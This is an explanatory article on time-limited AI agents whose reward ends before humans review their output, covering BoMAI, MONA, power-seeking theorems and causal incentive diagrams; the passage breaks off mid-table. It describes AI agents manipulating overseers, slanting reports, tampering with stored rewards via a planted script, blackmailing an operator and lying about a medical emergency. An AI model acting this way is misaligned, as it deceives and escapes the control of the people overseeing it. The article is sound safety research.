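# Time-limited AI agents: ending an AI's reward before its output is examined

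## What is a time-limited AI agent?

A time-limited AI agent is an AI system whose reward stops at a fixed time, before anyone examines its work. Suppose an engineering firm leaves such a system to design a pump housing overnight. A simulation program scores the drafts for strength, weight and cost, and the score becomes final at 6:00. The engineers arrive at 9:00, review the design and decide whether to build it. Their decision doesn't change the score, and the firm never uses that decision to train the system.

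A time-limited AI agent works to maximise only the rewards it receives during a period called the reward window, which closes before anyone inspects its output. Nothing people do after that can raise the agent's reward, so it has no reward-based reason to manipulate them.

If the firm had used the engineers' verdict as the reward, the agent would have earned as much for a housing that only looks sound as for one that is sound, and as much again for a covering note that talked the engineers out of testing it. The agent could still gain by swaying the engineers if the firm collected their opinions at 9:00 and logged them as the 6:00 score, so the score has to depend only on what has happened by 6:00. Even then, an agent with access to e-mail could write to an engineer at 2:00 and ask for a more generous simulation. Some designs therefore add a seal, a physical or software barrier between the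 agent and the outside world until the cutoff.

### Reward, policy and horizon

Reinforcement learning is a way of building a system by scoring its behaviour. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe three steps. The designers construct a reward signal that expresses their satisfaction. They write an algorithm that learns to pick the actions with the highest expected reward. Then they make sure that doing the intended task earns more reward than anything else the agent could do. The reward is a number, between 0 and 1 in their setup, that arrives after each action. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed so far, and the agent learns by improving that rule. An episode is one self-contained run, such as one night's work on the housing or one game of chess, after which the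 reward count restarts.

A good action often pays late. A chess player gives up a pawn now for a better position ten moves on, and an agent that looked only at the next reward would never learn to do so. Designers therefore usually have the agent maximise a sum of present and future rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, write out the standard objective, in which a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward according to how many steps away it is:

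r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … + γᵀr_T

Here r₀ is the reward for the current action and T is the horizon, the last step that the sum includes. Setting γ to 0 leaves only r₀. Researchers call an agent myopic if it gives no weight to consequences beyond a short horizon, and an agent with γ at 0 is the extreme case. A time-limited agent need not be that myopic. The one that Cohen and colleagues describe gives full weight to every reward left in its current episode and none to rewards from later episodes, so it can still accept less reward now for a larger total by the end of the episode.

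An agent that will collect rewards over a long period gains from power, almost whatever the rewards are for. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) makes this claim precise. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it by averaging how well an optimal agent would do under randomly drawn reward functions. In a toy world where every place carries a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent stuck permanently in one place collects 1/2 per step on average. The theory represents an agent that has been switched off in this way. An agent that can settle in the better of two places collects 2/3 on average, the expected value of the larger of two random draws. With three places to choose from, it would collect 3/4.

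The proof relies on a kind of symmetry. If one branch of the world contains a copy of everything on another branch and something more, then the richer branch is optimal under more reward functions. Many environments in which people can shut the agent down have this structure, and Turner and colleagues show that in these environments keeping options open is optimal under most reward functions. Their theorems cover only optimal policies, and they leave extending the results to the policies that real training produces for later work.

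Options are useful later, so their value depends on how far ahead the agent looks. When γ is 0, the agent considers only the reward of the next state. In Turner and colleagues' example, if the designers draw the rewards of all states from the same distribution, the branch with more options beyond it is no more likely to be the best choice than the branch with fewer. Power can still have some value over a short horizon, however. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that greedier policies, those with γ near 0, might tend to accumulate short-term power, and far-sighted ones long-term power. The overnight design system could still gain from seizing extra computers at midnight if they helped it achieve a higher score by 6:00.

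The people who give an agent its rewards are part of its environment, and influencing them can greatly increase the reward it gets. In the extreme case described by Cohen and colleagues, an agent that took over the world and neutralised everyone able to stop it could set its own reward to the maximum for the rest of its lifetime. They call this reward hijacking and regard it as correct behaviour for a reward maximiser, not a malfunction. In a much milder case that already occurs, language models trained on human ratings can become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues class this as reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through behaviour that the designers do not want. A cutoff affects only influence that would increase reward after it, so it does not prevent flattery that earns reward before then.

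### What a cutoff is not

A timeout stops a program after a set number of minutes, and a token budget stops a language model after a set number of tokens, the fragments of words that it reads and writes. Both limit how long the system runs, but not which consequences affect its reward. The firm could switch its design system off at 6:00 and still have trained it, over hundreds of earlier nights, on what the engineers thought of its designs at 9:00. The system would then spend the night producing whatever pleases the engineers, though it is never running when they arrive. A system can also keep running past its cutoff, when it can no longer earn reward.

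Cohen and colleagues use both sorts of limit in one design. The time limit is there only to keep the episode from lasting forever. Under a separate rule, when someone presses the button to open the door of the agent's sealed room, every remaining step of the episode gets a reward of 0, and then the door opens.

Credentials that expire limit what a system can access later, but they don't change its incentives. Suppose an administrator gives the system a key to the firm's file server that stops working at 6:00. This is sensible practice, but if the system's rewards continue past 6:00, it gains by using the key before it expires, for example by copying files, scheduling a job for noon, or leaving a message for someone who can renew the key. A time-limited agent with a key valid for a year would still have access after its reward cutoff, but it would have no reward to gain from using it.

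Exponential discounting comes closer, since it makes later rewards matter less, but they never stop mattering. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, a reward at 9:00 counts 97% as much as the same reward at 6:00. A reward a week after 6:00 counts about 18% as much, and one a month after counts about 0.07% as much. An agent that could secure a steady stream of rewards would add up even these small amounts, and 97% of the total weight on rewards after 6:00 falls on rewards after 9:00.

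A much steeper discount would shrink rewards after 6:00, but it would also shrink the reward for the night's work. Reducing a 9:00 reward to 1% of a 6:00 reward takes a factor of about 0.215 per hour. If the system starts work at 20:00, the same factor reduces the final score at 6:00 to about two ten-millionths of the value of an equal reward at the start, so the agent has almost no reason to finish the housing well. A cutoff avoids this because it gives full weight to rewards up to 6:00 and none to later ones. Exponential discounting gives later rewards no weight only when γ is exactly 0, and then it also removes everything after the next reward, including the rest of the night's work.

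Whether an AI agent is time-limited depends on when its reward ends, not on how long its task takes. A system that answers a customer's e-mail works for perhaps three seconds, but if its developers reward it according to whether the customer still holds an account a year later, it has a reason to influence the customer throughout that year. Another system might spend three months on a mathematical proof and earn its whole reward from a program that checks the proof on the last day. Nothing that happens after the check adds to its reward.

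The length of a task is therefore separate from an agent's horizon of concern, which is how far into the future consequences still influence its choices. The two are easy to confuse because people who test AI models often use "time horizon" to mean the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. That figure measures the model's ability and is not evidence of its horizon of concern. A model that can finish a week-long project might give weight to consequences over only the next minute or over the next century.

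Short-sighted training can also produce behaviour that is coherent over long stretches. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of language models that learned by predicting the next token, yet write coherent paragraphs. A developer therefore cannot simply infer a model's horizon of concern from its behaviour, and cannot entirely infer it from the reward either. A formal agent maximises its specified objective by definition, but a language model has whatever dispositions training instilled, and some of these may concern things that were never part of the reward. Experiments are needed to find out whether a short reward window produces a short horizon of concern.

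A narrow goal does not make an agent time-limited, and neither does a short task. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) recalls a remark that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky made in conversation around 1990. Playing the best possible game of chess is a narrow goal, yet an agent could serve it by converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. A game of chess takes only an afternoon, but the problem arises because the goal is to play the best possible game and has no deadline.

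### Where the idea comes from

This line of work began with question-answering systems. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) studied the "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions, and concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. A variant from 2017 chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. In 2019 Drexler proposed limiting the system's task instead of its output channel. He pictured advanced AI as a collection of services, each with bounded scope and duration, and argued that pursuing survival or resources would waste resources and bring no net benefit to such a task. His example is Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the sentence it has received. The argument is convincing for translation, but a small task would not be enough for the e-mail system with the year-long reward.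 Drexler adds that developers can use optimisation pressure to suppress planning that goes beyond the task.

Also in 2019, Cohen and colleagues, who acknowledge the oracle work as a source, built the time limit into the reward. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), operates in a sealed room and maximises only the reward of its current episode. They prove a safety theorem about it under stated assumptions. A 2022 proposal used a shutdown timer instead of a sealed room. The agent's reward function changes at a set time, and an agent still running by then loses more than it could have earned before. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied short-sighted reward to language models. Their training method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), rewards each step according to an overseer's forecast of its usefulness, never according to what happens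 later. The limit therefore applies to each step rather than to the whole task. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they judged the risks of those systems too limited to justify the possible loss of performance. They presented it as preparation for AI with strongly superhuman capabilities.

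## Why would closing the reward window remove the reason to manipulate overseers?

BoMAI and MONA rest on the same short argument. For the overnight design system, whose score becomes final at 6:00 and whose work the engineers review at 9:00, the argument has three premises:

1. The agent chooses its actions only for the reward they bring inside the reward window.
2. Nothing that overseers do after the cutoff changes that reward.
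3. The agent believes that nothing overseers do after the cutoff changes that reward.

If all three hold, the agent has nothing to gain by influencing what the engineers do at 9:00. It could leave them a misleading note, but the note wouldn't raise its score.

In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, an extended version of their BoMAI paper, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) explain that BoMAI cannot affect the world outside its sealed room until the operator leaves, which ends the episode. By then it has received every reward it was working for. A plan to gain power outside might succeed, but too late to increase that reward.

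An agent can still increase its reward by influencing its overseers before the cutoff, so a great deal depends on who or what gives the reward. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still has an incentive to convince a human rater that an action will turn out well.

An agent plans using its beliefs, so the first and third premises are enough to determine what it will see as worth doing. The second premise matters because a capable agent may discover that one of its beliefs is false. It also matters because training may not depend on the agent's beliefs at all. If the engineers' verdict actually affects the score, training will reinforce whatever swayed the engineers, even if the agent never knew why it scored well.

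### How each premise could be false

The first premise is false if the agent wants something besides its score. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes "influence-seekers", systems that do whatever keeps them in use, even if that means less reward. The engineers' verdict would matter a great deal to such a system, since they could reject its design and stop using it. An agent could score highly and still have such a motive. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it adapts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards, and points out that the model might want the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Two systems could therefore earn the same score every night but respond quite differently to a chance to sway the engineers.

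The second premise can fail for ordinary reasons. Suppose the engineers find a crack in the housing at 9:00, and the firm lowers the 6:00 score before training on it, so that the score measures the design more accurately. The reward window now closes at the last correction, and the agent gains if the engineers overlook the crack. Giving several designs a shared score has a similar effect. Redwood Research defines an episode as "a set of actions that share reward with the current action". If the firm gave one score for a whole month of designs, the episode would last a month, even if the program restarted every evening, and nearly every morning's review would fall inside the window.

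The second premise could also fail in a stranger way, through tampering. BoMAI's rewards remain in computer memory after its episode ends, and they could be changed there. Cohen and colleagues imagine an agent that tricks the operator into starting a process, after he leaves the room, that rewrites the memory cell holding the reward. The design system's covering note might likewise include a "test script" that edits the score file when an engineer runs it at 9:15. The firm could guard against this by completing the training update at 6:00, before anyone opens the output. Editing the score later would then not affect the update, because no program would read the score again.

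Even if the score really is final, the agent may not believe it. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "properly unambitious" when influence over the outside world is useless for getting reward, and they point out that the agent must also believe this. BoMAI has to learn how its world works from experience, which may not show whether its reward is the number the operator gives or the number the computer has stored. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen, but under the stored-number hypothesis it would have a reason to arrange tampering. Cohen and colleagues respond by biasing the agent's starting beliefs.

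Telling the agent that its score is final may not help much, because the agent may not believe it. Redwood Research discusses a related case, the "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training inside an isolated container and watch what it does. The model may well not trust the offer, since it can't rule out that the developers will interrupt it and train against whatever it did. Developers could build a reputation for honesty or train the model to be credulous, but Redwood Research warns that these measures might fail.

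A model could also be mistaken about where its window ends. Redwood Research argues that if a model treats its entire deployment as one long episode, taking over becomes a much more plausible way for it to get a high reward. The essay also mentions, as speculation, a model that expects future AIs to seize power and reward it retroactively for helping.

### The argument as a causal diagram

A causal influence diagram shows which variables an agent could use to raise its reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) builds these diagrams from the agent's decision, the utilities it tries to maximise (here, its rewards), and whatever else matters in the situation. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second, and the arrows never form a loop. The theory handles one decision at a time, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy, so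 a night's work on the pump housing can count as a single decision.

Researchers first asked which variables an agent would like to control if it could. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) cites an older definition of the value of control as the most a decision-maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to control a variable for them. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Carey, Langlois and colleagues object that such a measure includes things the agent cannot bring about. For example, a chess program would always value its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause it.

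Carey and colleagues therefore look for variables that are both useful and possible to control. Their example is a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has an incentive to control attendance, because the decision affects attendance, which affects test results. Illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer has no incentive to control it because putting a lecture online doesn't make anyone ill or well.

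Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. To check whether an agent has one on a variable X, suppose that the agent acts as it normally would, but X takes the value it would have taken under a different decision, d. Write X(d) for that value and U for the agent's total utility. The agent has the incentive if, under every optimal policy, some alternative d in some situation changes the utility it can expect:

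E[U with X set to X(d)] ≠ E[U]

They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to X and on to a utility. If no path runs from the decision to X, then X takes the same value whatever the agent decides. If no path runs from X to a utility, then changing X leaves the utility as it was. Either way the two sides of the formula are equal, so there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. For any diagram that does have such a path, they show how to choose the remaining details so that the incentive appears, though the path alone does not guarantee it.

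Everitt and colleagues' main example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system may gain by changing the opinions. For instance, it might show posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The system can still change the user's opinions, and the designers haven't forbidden it, but doing so no longer affects the reward.

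A time limit does the same thing to the opinions of inspectors. Two paths start from the design system's decision:

- design and covering note → simulation → score at 6:00
- design and covering note → engineers' opinion → verdict at 9:00 → later reward

If the agent counts later rewards, the second path ends in a utility, and the agent can have an incentive to control the engineers' opinion. Everitt and colleagues interpret the worry about an advanced AI manipulating its human overseer as a worry about this kind of incentive. If the agent counts only the 6:00 score, the second path no longer ends in a utility, so the agent has no such incentive. The first path still does, so the agent keeps its incentive to influence the simulation, by good engineering or by exploiting a bug.

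Farquhar and colleagues prove a matching result for MONA. When the agent takes an action, it has a control incentive on the current state and on the reward and approval for that action, but not on any later state or reward. An agent under ordinary reinforcement learning also has a control incentive on every later state and reward until the episode ends.

The diagram also makes it easier to see what goes wrong when a premise is false. If the system wants to remain in use next month, then being in use next month is also a utility, and an arrow runs to it from the engineers' verdict. If the firm corrects the score after the review, an arrow runs from the verdict to the score. If an outsider raises the score before 6:00 in return for a slanted design, that also creates a path, because slanting the design now earns the system a higher score before the window closes.

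If the agent merely has false beliefs, the true diagram doesn't change, but the agent plans with a different one. Cohen and colleagues therefore warn that a diagram's "nice" properties don't guarantee that the agent will behave nicely.

Everitt and colleagues note two other limits of the method. The causal relationships have to be known in advance, and the diagrams cannot compare the strength of different incentives, which would require numbers. In a diagram, a path that would bring the agent a thousandth of a point looks the same as one that would bring it a thousand points.

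### A worked example

Suppose the design system can hand over either an honest design report or one slanted to win the engineers' trust. Writing the slanted report takes effort away from the design, so it earns a little less reward in the window. But the reward in each of ten later periods depends on how much the engineers trust the system.

| | Honest | Slanted |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the window | 0.8 | 0.7 |
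| Reward in ten later periods | 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 | 10 × 0.9 = 9.0 |
| Total | 5.8 | 9.7 |

An agent that counts all its reward compares 5.8 for an honest report with 9.7 for a slanted one, so it slants the report, giving up 0.1 now for an extra 4.0 later. A windowed agent counts only the reward it gets before the window closes. It compares 0.8 with 0.7 and writes the honest report. Both agents have the same abilities and may understand the engineers equally well. Even if the windowed agent predicted the extra 4.0 exactly, it would make the same choice.

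In the same example, the agent reports honestly only if it is almost sure that its score is final. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the ten later rewards counting towards its total after all. The honest report is then worth 0.8 + 5p and the slanted one 0.7 + 9p. These are equal when p is 0.025, so the agent slants the report if it thinks there is more than a 2.5% chance that later rewards count.

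This margin shrinks as the possible future reward grows. With a hundred later periods instead of ten, a doubt of more than 0.25% would be enough to make manipulation worthwhile. If the agent thinks a successful takeover would bring it the maximum reward for a very long time, almost any doubt would be enough. A time limit therefore protects least when the agent could gain the most from manipulation, unless the agent is nearly certain that the window has closed.

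BoMAI avoids part of this difficulty by choosing the single most probable model of the world at the start of each episode and planning as if it were true, instead of averaging over several models. If BoMAI assigns a 2.5% probability to a model in which later events could affect its reward, that model has no influence on its plans as long as another is more probable. But if that model ever becomes the most probable one, BoMAI will act on it with full confidence.

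### Indifference

Suppose that the slanted report takes no effort away from the design, so that both reports earn 0.8 in the window. The long-horizon agent compares 5.8 with 9.8 and still slants its report. The windowed agent has no reason to prefer either report, so it may hand over the honest one or the slanted one.

Closing the reward window removes a reason to manipulate people without giving the agent a reason to avoid it. Instrumental control incentives, as Everitt and colleagues define them, exclude side effects. Every optimal policy might affect some variable in the same way, but the agent has no such incentive to control it if the agent's utility doesn't depend on that variable. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) similarly defines intention by the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, so an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it obtain utility.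 A windowed agent can therefore mislead the engineers, but in this framework it cannot do so intentionally if their opinion doesn't affect its reward.

How much this matters depends on whether the agent produces harmful output by chance or looks for it. Suppose 1,000 designs tie for the top score and ten of them have a flaw that the engineers would miss. An agent that picks among the 1,000 at random will hand over a flawed design on about 1% of nights, or three in 300. An agent that benefits from missed flaws will look for one of the ten every night. Three bad housings could still be very costly, but the firm can deal with them as it would with any unreliable supplier, by measuring the failure rate and adding tests. More tests help much less against an agent that searches for designs that pass them.

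Side effects can be worse than chance because they can bias the designs in the same direction every night. If the simulation gives slightly higher scores to smooth surfaces, and smooth surfaces happen to hide cracks, then every high-scoring design will be hard to inspect. The engineers are misled even though the agent isn't trying to hide anything. A tie-breaking rule wouldn't help, because the smooth designs score higher than the others. The firm would have to notice the pattern and change the simulation.

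An indifferent agent also gives no weight to later harm. If a reckless design scores 0.801 and a careful one 0.800, it chooses the reckless one, however much damage follows at noon. Cohen and colleagues consider whether BoMAI might blackmail the operator into giving it a high reward by threatening to cause damage outside the room. It would have no incentive to disable the threat afterwards. They give two reasons for thinking this not extremely dangerous. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after he leaves the room. And a threat of catastrophe is probably not the most credible one available to it. The first reason is stronger, but it depends on the operator recognising the threat and then doing nothing, and a firm that wants to build the pump housing has to do something with the output.

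A windowed agent's indifference is also useful because it has no reason to protect the reputation of its earlier work. Cohen and colleagues suggest that operators who have caught one faulty proposal could return with a better understanding of the problem, hear a new proposal, and in the next episode ask for the best argument that it will fail. A long-horizon agent might defend its earlier proposal to keep the operators' trust, but BoMAI would earn reward for a convincing argument against it. That argument might also mislead the operators, but Cohen and colleagues regard such deception as a fault that people can correct by trial and error, because the agent isn't using the time to gain power outside.

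Agents may often break ties in favor of honesty without any special rule. Farquhar and colleagues expect opaque strategies for influencing the future to have extra drawbacks, so an agent has no reason to use them if they bring no extra reward. This is true in the first version of the example, where slanting loses the agent 0.1. But some misleading reports take less work than honest ones. An agent under time pressure might leave a weak joint out of the covering note just because describing it takes more work.

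BoMAI's algorithm breaks ties arbitrarily, but a designer could add an explicit rule for them. Choosing at random would at least prevent a steady lean towards misleading output when such output is rare among the tied options. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* offers some evidence that training can produce random choice where designers want it. Its experiments used a special reward function to train simple agents in gridworlds (small grids of squares that the agents move around) to choose randomly between longer and shorter runs while still pursuing their goals effectively within each. The result doesn't show that the method would also work for choosing between honest and slanted reports.

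Another rule would favour a safe default. Among designs with equal scores, the system could hand over the one closest to a standard housing, with a covering note in a fixed format that lists every known weakness. This would help with the slanted report if a program could check the format before 6:00. The rule must not refer to what the engineers will think at 9:00. An instruction to choose "the design that the inspectors will be happiest with" would restore the agent's reason to influence their opinion, which the cutoff had removed.

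A rule that applies only to exact ties would also be fragile. When both reports earn 0.8, an agent that averages over its doubts will slant the report if it gives later rewards any weight. With p at 0.1%, the honest report is worth 0.805 and the slanted one 0.809, so they no longer tie. It would be better to treat all designs within 0.01 of the best as equal and choose the safest. This would lower the score by at most 0.01 and still work with p as high as 0.25%. But if the designers could reliably tell which design is safest, they could also put that judgement into the reward. Tie-breaking helps mainly with simple precautions, such as a fixed format for notes, which a program can check easily and which designers might not want to trade off against performance.

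A language model may have no explicit step that compares scores and breaks ties. If honest and slanted reports earn the same reward, the model's behaviour will depend on dispositions it acquired elsewhere, including from the text it learned from and any training meant to give it a character. Farquhar and colleagues mention character as a possible source of trouble, since a model might pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Character could also help, because a model with a settled habit of reporting known weaknesses would probably report the weak joint even if doing so made no difference to its score.

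## How does the sealed-room design work, and what has been proved about it?

Unlike a language model, BoMAI explicitly compares how much reward different plans should bring and picks the best. This allowed Cohen and colleagues to prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. Under an extra assumption about computer memory, they also prove that it very probably ends up planning as though nothing outside its room could affect its reward. The theorems don't give the number of episodes this takes, and no real computer could run the algorithm.

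### The room

Suppose the engineering firm locks an engineer in a room with BoMAI to design the pump housing. At each timestep, BoMAI puts a short text on a screen, and the engineer, who is the operator, types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The computer has no connection to the outside world, and its operating system is mathematically proved to work as specified. If the engineer presses the button to leave with 40 timesteps left in the episode, BoMAI receives 40 rewards of 0 before the door opens. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

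Cohen and colleagues stress that having a human operator in the room is not a safety measure. A program could give the rewards for simple tasks, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises a good argument or a promising research proposal. The operator can judge these, but would reward BoMAI just as much for a wrong answer that was convincing.

Cohen invited criticism of an early version of the design in a forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), and awarded $365 in prizes to eight comments. One winner, Wei Dai, pointed out that BoMAI has a reason to keep the operator in the room, because it receives zero reward once the operator leaves. Suppose the operator lists some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. BoMAI would answer no even if they do, because a yes would make the operator leave. One simple remedy from the discussion, which Cohen accepted as possible,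 is to let the operator enter a single reward that ends the episode.

### How BoMAI learns and plans

BoMAI starts with a huge collection of world-models. Each is a program that takes everything that has happened so far and BoMAI's next action, and gives probabilities for the reply and reward that will follow. BoMAI gives every world-model a starting weight, called its prior. After each timestep, it updates the weights using Bayes' rule: it multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to what actually happened, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. If one model gave the engineer's reply a probability of 80% and another gave it 40%, the first model's weight doubles relative to the second's.

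At the start of each episode, BoMAI takes the world-model with the greatest weight, ν, and looks for the policy π with the highest value. The value is the reward it can expect in the rest of the episode:

V(π, ν) = E[rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + rₘ₋₁]

The current timestep is j, and m is the number of timesteps in an episode, which are numbered from 0. E is the average, under ν, over everything that could happen if BoMAI follows π from this point. The sum has no discount factor and stops at the last timestep of the episode.

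A learner that always followed its favourite model might never find out that the model was wrong about something useful. BoMAI therefore sometimes hands a whole episode to a human mentor, a different person from the operator, who chooses its actions. The probability of doing so is

p = min(1, η × IG)

where IG is the information BoMAI expects to gain and η is a constant that the designers choose. More exactly, IG measures how far BoMAI expects its beliefs to move if the mentor takes the episode, counting both its beliefs about the world and its beliefs about how the mentor acts. If η is 2 and the expected gain is 0.1, the mentor takes over with a probability of 20%.

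BoMAI could explore by itself, but Cohen thought this too dangerous. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* he explained that the curious agents he had considered would have to try killing everyone to check that it wasn't "a weird cheat code".

### Four theorems about ability

The theorems about BoMAI's ability assume that its collection of world-models includes the true description of the world, and that a similar collection of policies includes the mentor's policy. This is plausible only if the collections are enormous. Cohen and colleagues suggest that each could contain every computable function.

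The first theorem about BoMAI shows that it needs the mentor less and less. Over infinitely many episodes, the squares of its hand-over probabilities have a finite expected sum. This is because BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount of information to gain. It hands over with a probability proportional to the information it expects from the mentor, so the information it expects to gain in any episode is at least proportional to the square of that probability. The initial uncertainty therefore limits the expected sum of the squares. A probability of 1/i in episode i would satisfy the theorem, and the mentor would then take about 14 of the first million episodes on average.

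The limit on this sum can still be very large. It is η times the initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, divided by the product of the prior weights BoMAI gives to the true world-model and the mentor's true policy. If each weight were one in a million, the limit would be a trillion times η times the initial uncertainty.

Two more theorems show that, with probability 1, BoMAI's chosen world-model comes to give the right probabilities for what happens in an episode, both when the mentor picks the actions and when BoMAI follows its own plan.

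The fourth theorem follows from those two. BoMAI picks the plan that its model predicts will earn the most reward, and the model eventually predicts rewards correctly for both BoMAI's plan and the mentor's policy. If the mentor's policy would earn more, the model would predict this, and BoMAI would choose a plan at least as good. So for any margin, however small, BoMAI falls short of the mentor by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes.

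Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence because the result doesn't depend on the task. They conjecture, but do not prove, that BoMAI will do far better than the mentor in practice, since people probably learn only a fraction of what their observations could teach them. For example, if an operator supplied enough data about cancer, BoMAI might produce a groundbreaking research proposal even if the mentor knew little about the disease.

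### Why accurate predictions are not enough

The prediction theorems cover only what happens when BoMAI or its mentor acts as it normally does, not the results of actions that neither takes. Cohen and colleagues found that this gap allows a dangerous mistake about the reward.

The mistake about stored rewards can persist through any amount of ordinary experience. In one world-model, BoMAI's reward is the number the engineer types. In another, it is the number that the computer's memory holds for that timestep a year later. As long as nobody alters the memory, Bayes' rule multiplies both models' weights by the same factor at each update, so if the stored-number model starts with slightly more weight, it keeps its lead.

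An agent that planned with the stored-number model would want to influence what happened during the following year, even if all its predictions about its own episodes had been correct. The starting weights therefore have to favour the typed-number model.

### A prior that freezes the outside world

Cohen and colleagues exploit the fact that it takes memory to predict what the engineer will do after leaving. They write each world-model as a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The machine has two tapes for its working, and it alternates between two phases:

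- During an episode, the machine reads BoMAI's actions and writes the replies and rewards. It can move only along a short working tape with a fixed number of cells, ℓ.
- Between episodes, the machine can also use a working tape of unlimited length, but it cannot write any replies or rewards.

A model of the true situation fits this arrangement well. During the episode, it only has to track the room, which has a finite number of possible states. It doesn't have to update the rest of the world while the door is shut, because no information leaves the room during that time. Once the door opens, it can use the unlimited tape to work out everything that happened outside, including any new ideas the engineer brings back for the next episode.

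The stored-number model has to write the reward during the episode, but its reward depends on what the engineer does over the following year. It therefore has to simulate that year on the short tape before the episode ends, so the short tape must be longer to hold the simulation.

The prior gives less weight to world-models that need a longer tape. A model's starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts with one ten-billionth of the other's weight, other things being equal. In the 2021 version, Cohen and colleagues also count the machine's internal states, since a program could use them as extra memory. Doubling the number of states counts as one more cell.

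Cohen's early version penalised computing time instead. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano showed that this penalty would have almost no effect for an enormous number of episodes. A program could prepare a table of predictions for every possible sequence of actions before the first episode began, and the prior didn't penalise that preparation time. The two-tape design blocks the most obvious version of this trick, because a model could prepare a huge table between episodes but couldn't search the unlimited tape for it during an episode.

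### The safety theorem

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts match some real quantity that BoMAI's actions during the episode cannot affect through the outside world. The number the engineer types is such a quantity, unlike the number in memory a year later. The match must hold for every possible sequence of actions, including those BoMAI never tries. An agent that plans with a benign model has no reason to influence the outside world.

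The theorem depends on the Space Requirements Assumption. Under this assumption, any world-model that predicts the results of BoMAI's actual behaviour almost perfectly, but is not benign, needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model does. "Almost perfectly" is a strict condition, because the model's probabilities for the entire future may differ from the true ones by no more than some small amount, ε.

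Given this assumption, the Eventual Benignity theorem concerns the probability that, from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign model. As β approaches 0, that probability approaches 1. The proof has three parts:

1. With probability 1, BoMAI's chosen model eventually predicts the results of its behaviour almost perfectly.
2. By assumption, any such model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model.
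3. If β is small enough, the chosen model very probably ends up needing no more memory than the true model.

If all three hold, the chosen model must eventually be benign, because otherwise it would need more memory than the true model and also no more than the true model, which is a contradiction.

Step 3 rests on a known result about Bayesian prediction. Rival models sometimes fit the evidence better than the true model by luck, but the probability that they keep returning to a lead of c to 1 is at most 1/c. If the true model starts with more than 1,000 times the combined weight of all the models that need more memory, the chance that those models keep returning to the top is below 0.1%.

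The designers couldn't calculate how small β would have to be for this, because they don't know the true program. Suppose that a world-model's prior is β^ℓ multiplied by a factor for the program itself, and that the true program's share of these factors is one billionth, which is generous for a program that describes the whole world. For the true model to start 1,000 times ahead, β would have to be about 10⁻¹².

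An extremely small β would be safer, but BoMAI would then learn very slowly. If β were 10⁻¹² and one world-model needed a million more cells (about 125 kilobytes) than a cruder one, evidence would have to double the larger model's odds about 40 million times before BoMAI preferred it.

### Does a dangerous model really need more memory?

The Space Requirements Assumption rests on the intuition that simulating the room and the outside world takes more memory than simulating the room alone. This is plausible, but the engineer in the room thinks about the outside world. To predict what she will type, a model may have to represent what she expects to happen after she leaves. David Krueger won a prize for raising a version of this problem against the early design. If a model already simulates a person's thoughts about the future, it might reuse that work to simulate the future itself. Cohen replied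 that the reuse wouldn't be perfect, so the dangerous model, which also simulates the outside world, would still need more memory. A small difference would be enough for the theorem, but nobody has proved that there always is one.

The intuition also leaves out some models that the assumption covers. Cohen and colleagues point out that a world-model can fail to be benign because its rewards don't match anything recognisable. Such a model might not simulate the outside world, so it is unclear why it would need more memory than the true one.

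Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in OpenAI Gym, a collection of small test environments for reinforcement learning, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They measured the size of an environment by how many numbers it takes to describe its state. For each environment, they took the neural networks that scored above the median on the public leaderboard and picked the smallest, measured by its widest layer. This gave them ten cases:

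| Numbers describing the state | Width of the network |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 6 | 64 |
| 8 | 64 and 128 |
| 11 | 64 and 110 |
| 24 | 400 and 1,600 |

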